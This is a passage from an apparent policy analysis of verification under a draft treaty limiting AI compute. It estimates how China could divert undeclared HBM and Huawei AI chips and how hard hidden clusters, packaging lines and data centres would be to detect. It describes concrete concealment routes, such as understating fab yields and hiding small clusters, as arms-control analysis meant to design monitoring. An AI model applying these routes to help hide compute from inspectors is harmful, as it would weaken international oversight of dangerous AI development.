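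Machine imports give earlier warning, because a plant has to install machines before it can use them. Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond dies without solder, publishes its Chinese revenue every quarter. Chinese customers accounted for roughly 27% of its sales in early 2025 and 45% by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI, which calls this a noisy signal. Most HBM still uses solder joints, and other memory and logic makers buy the same machines, so the figures set only a loose limit on future stacking capacity. EV Group, which makes machines for bonding whole wafers, is private and publishes no accounts. Imports of blank wafers and chemicals would be even less informative, since ordinary DRAM needs them too.

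Taking a chip apart can reveal who made its parts and how advanced they are. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. A teardown of the newer Ascend 950PR could settle whether it contains HBM, but not how many of the chips exist. Analysts also have to wait until someone can buy the product. TechInsights, a teardown firm, told Tom's Hardware that it had measured CXMT's fourth-generation memory but had not yet analysed the fifth. It would never receive chips that went straight from a packaging house to a secret data centre.

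Human sources can reveal what none of these methods can, including the diversion itself. The best public figure for CXMT's HBM3E yield came from two unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence work among the few kinds of verification that a country may be able to do without the other side's consent, but they warn that its effectiveness is unclear and that third countries would find the results hard to check. The draft treaty would offer informants asylum and safe travel for their families. This kind of evidence has no typical delay, since an informant might warn of a diversion before it began, or nobody might ever come forward.

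Evidence that arrives three or four months late could still be useful in 2026, because it would leave about half a year before Huawei's entire output on Chinese HBM reached 100,000 H100e. At the 2028 rate, China could reach that amount before the quarter's accounts came out. Slower diversion would leave more time but be harder to notice. Diverting 5% of Huawei's 2028 output would yield 50,000 H100e, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any outside estimate.

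### Why the absence of secret factories is not enough

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity. They accept that as treaties set lower limits on computing power, a smaller and simpler plant might be enough to break the rules. They argue that even then, a secret fab would be easier to find than a secret data centre, so the search for data centres would fail before the search for fabs.

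The argument is convincing only for a complete new factory, which China would not need. CXMT could send unrecorded HBM stacks from its known plants to an undeclared packaging line, which can be small.

The proposal's last resort is to halt production at any plant where chips can't be tracked, but only the Chinese government could order that at a Hefei plant closed to inspectors. Tracking is also meant to work for any limit on cluster size, because inspectors follow every chip individually. But a chip that was never recorded would escape even a very strict limit.

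A plant that understated its yield by five percentage points could hide 24,000 H100e a year, enough to fill 24 clusters of 1,000 H100e. A cluster of that size can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, which makes undeclared output more worrying.

### Converting ordinary DRAM lines

CXMT could make much more HBM by switching capacity away from ordinary DRAM. The forecasts behind the table already include a gradual shift, with HBM's share of CXMT's wafers rising from 8.6% in 2026 to 20% in 2028. A government in a hurry could have CXMT switch one of its three existing plants, with about 100,000 wafers a month, entirely to HBM. At the yields modelled for 2026, this would add 1.8 million stacks a month, enough for 182,000 H100e a month, or about twice Huawei's estimated rate for 2028. But ordinary DRAM lines lack the machines that etch vias, thin wafers and stack dies.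 CXMT's new packaging plant in Shanghai will probably handle only 30,000 wafers a month, and assembling the extra chips would take 18,000 interposer wafers a month. The supply of stacking and packaging machines would therefore probably limit how fast production could grow. The switch would also cost CXMT about $1.5 billion a month in lost sales, based on its revenue so far this year, and shareholders would see the drop in the next quarterly report.

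### Losing foreign tools and servicing

Foreign toolmakers could stop servicing their machines if China left the treaty, as American firms did at Fujian Jinhua in 2018. This would do little to prevent a quick breakout. CXMT reportedly stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and most machines should be able to run for five weeks without manufacturer service. Even if yields fell by half, making 100,000 H100e at the 2028 rate would take only ten weeks. The effect on output in 2030 would be much larger, because the optimistic scenario needs 18 times as many HBM wafer starts as at the end of 2026 and correspondingly more machines.

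The treaty's other members could still put some pressure on China by restricting more equipment exports. Epoch AI lists several kinds of equipment that export controls do not cover, including machines that cut wafers into dies and inspection tools that check the dies' alignment. Restricting these now would slow China's expansion, but the other members would then have fewer new restrictions to threaten if China later withdrew.

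### Running short of packaging

If packaging houses could use only half of Huawei's HBM in 2028, making 100,000 H100e would take ten weeks instead of five. After a year, China would have enough unused stacks in storage for another 500,000 H100e, and could turn them into chips as soon as it had more packaging lines. A packaging shortage could therefore make a later breakout faster unless the treaty body counted stored stacks. The shortage would hardly affect a small secret programme, because diverting 5% of Huawei's 2028 output would take roughly 400 interposer wafers a month if the chips were still 950DTs. That is under 3% of the multi-chip packaging capacity that SJ Semiconductor plans.

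### An allowance for assumed Chinese output

If China kept its plants closed to inspectors, the other members could assume it was hiding a certain amount of computing power and adjust the limits to match. For 2026 they might assume 70,000 H100e, the gap between the high and low estimates of output with Chinese HBM. They could subtract that amount from China's quota of permitted chips, or let the United States keep an equal amount unmonitored.

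Subtracting the uncertain computing power from China's quota would give China a reason to open its plants, since accurate records could win back part of the quota. But if China were hiding nothing, it would lose quota for chips it didn't have. Giving the United States an allowance of unmonitored chips would instead preserve the balance between the two countries, but make both harder to check. The allowance would also have to grow. Chinese designers, including Huawei, could together make nearly 1.5 million H100e with Chinese HBM in 2028. If 44% of that remained uncertain, the allowance would reach about 650,000 H100e, enough for more than 500 prohibited training runs a month.

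An allowance suits a treaty meant mainly to stop either country from gaining a military or economic lead, but not the draft by Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent anyone from training a more dangerous model. Matching the other side's hidden chips only adds more places where someone could train one.

### Searching for data centres

The treaty body could look for the buildings that house AI chips instead of trying to count the chips. Under the draft treaty's timetable, authorities would find clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Much of this depends on sales records and on the country's own police and regulators. Without Chinese help, foreign governments would have to rely mainly on satellites, informants and whatever electricity data they could get.

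Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, and missed the four below that size. They conclude that outsiders can't rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a country actively hides its data centres. Electricity records are of limited help, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and other industrial sites also draw 10 megawatts around the clock. A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

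Diverting 5% of Huawei's output at the 2028 rate would fill fifty clusters of 1,000 H100e a year. Each cluster could reach the draft's training limit in about 12 days, under the assumptions of Scher and colleagues. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and each needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council. China would be a member, so it could block inspections at home. Removing that veto would make inspections more credible, but the United States would have to give up its veto too.

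A search would cost far less than giving up new chips, and governments already do some of this work. It would probably deter China from building one very large secret data centre, but it would miss many small ones.

### Halting new AI chips

Scher and colleagues mention a ban on all new AI chips as an alternative if governments could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. Violations of a ban would be easier to prove, because a single Ascend chip with a manufacturing date after the ban would be enough. Under a counting system, an inspector would have to show that the chip was missing from the accounts.

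But inspectors would still have to enter the plants under a ban because, as Scher and colleagues point out, someone would have to check that the plants had closed or were making only other kinds of chips. CXMT would still legally make ordinary DRAM, and the 950PR probably uses similar memory. SMIC would still make phone processors on the same machines that print logic dies for Huawei. If both companies stayed closed to inspectors, China could keep making some AI chips after everyone else had stopped.

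The United States and its allies would also lose much more production under the ban than China would. Nvidia alone should make about 23 million H100e in 2026, against roughly 1.1 million for all Chinese designers, so the allies would give up at least twenty units for each Chinese unit the ban prevented. China might find the ban attractive because it would stop the American lead from growing, but Washington would be unlikely to agree for the same reason. The draft's narrower rule, which halts production only at plants that nobody can track, would avoid these allied losses. It would affect almost only China, which could avoid the halt by opening the plants to monitoring.

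### A treaty of short duration

A treaty could also expire before Chinese production became large. If China diverted 5% of the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM from January 2027, it would have about 67,000 H100e after two years and, in the optimistic 2030 scenario, about a million after four. An early expiry date would avoid most of the growth in hidden chips if the diverted share was small. If China diverted 44%, it would have nearly 600,000 H100e after two years.

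Scher and colleagues doubt that a short pause would be enough. They think even five years might not give researchers time to learn to control very advanced AI, though it could reduce the risk substantially. A fixed end date would also work like a withdrawal that everyone could plan for, giving both China and the United States reason to build factories, store components and prepare training runs for the day the limits ended.

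Production caps could restrain those preparations, but inspectors would need access to Chinese plants to verify compliance. The draft treaty has no end date, and its first review is scheduled after three years. If members had to renew the treaty after two years, they could make renewal depend on access to CXMT and the packaging companies. China would then have to decide whether to grant access by the start of 2029, before the largest forecast increases in its HBM production.
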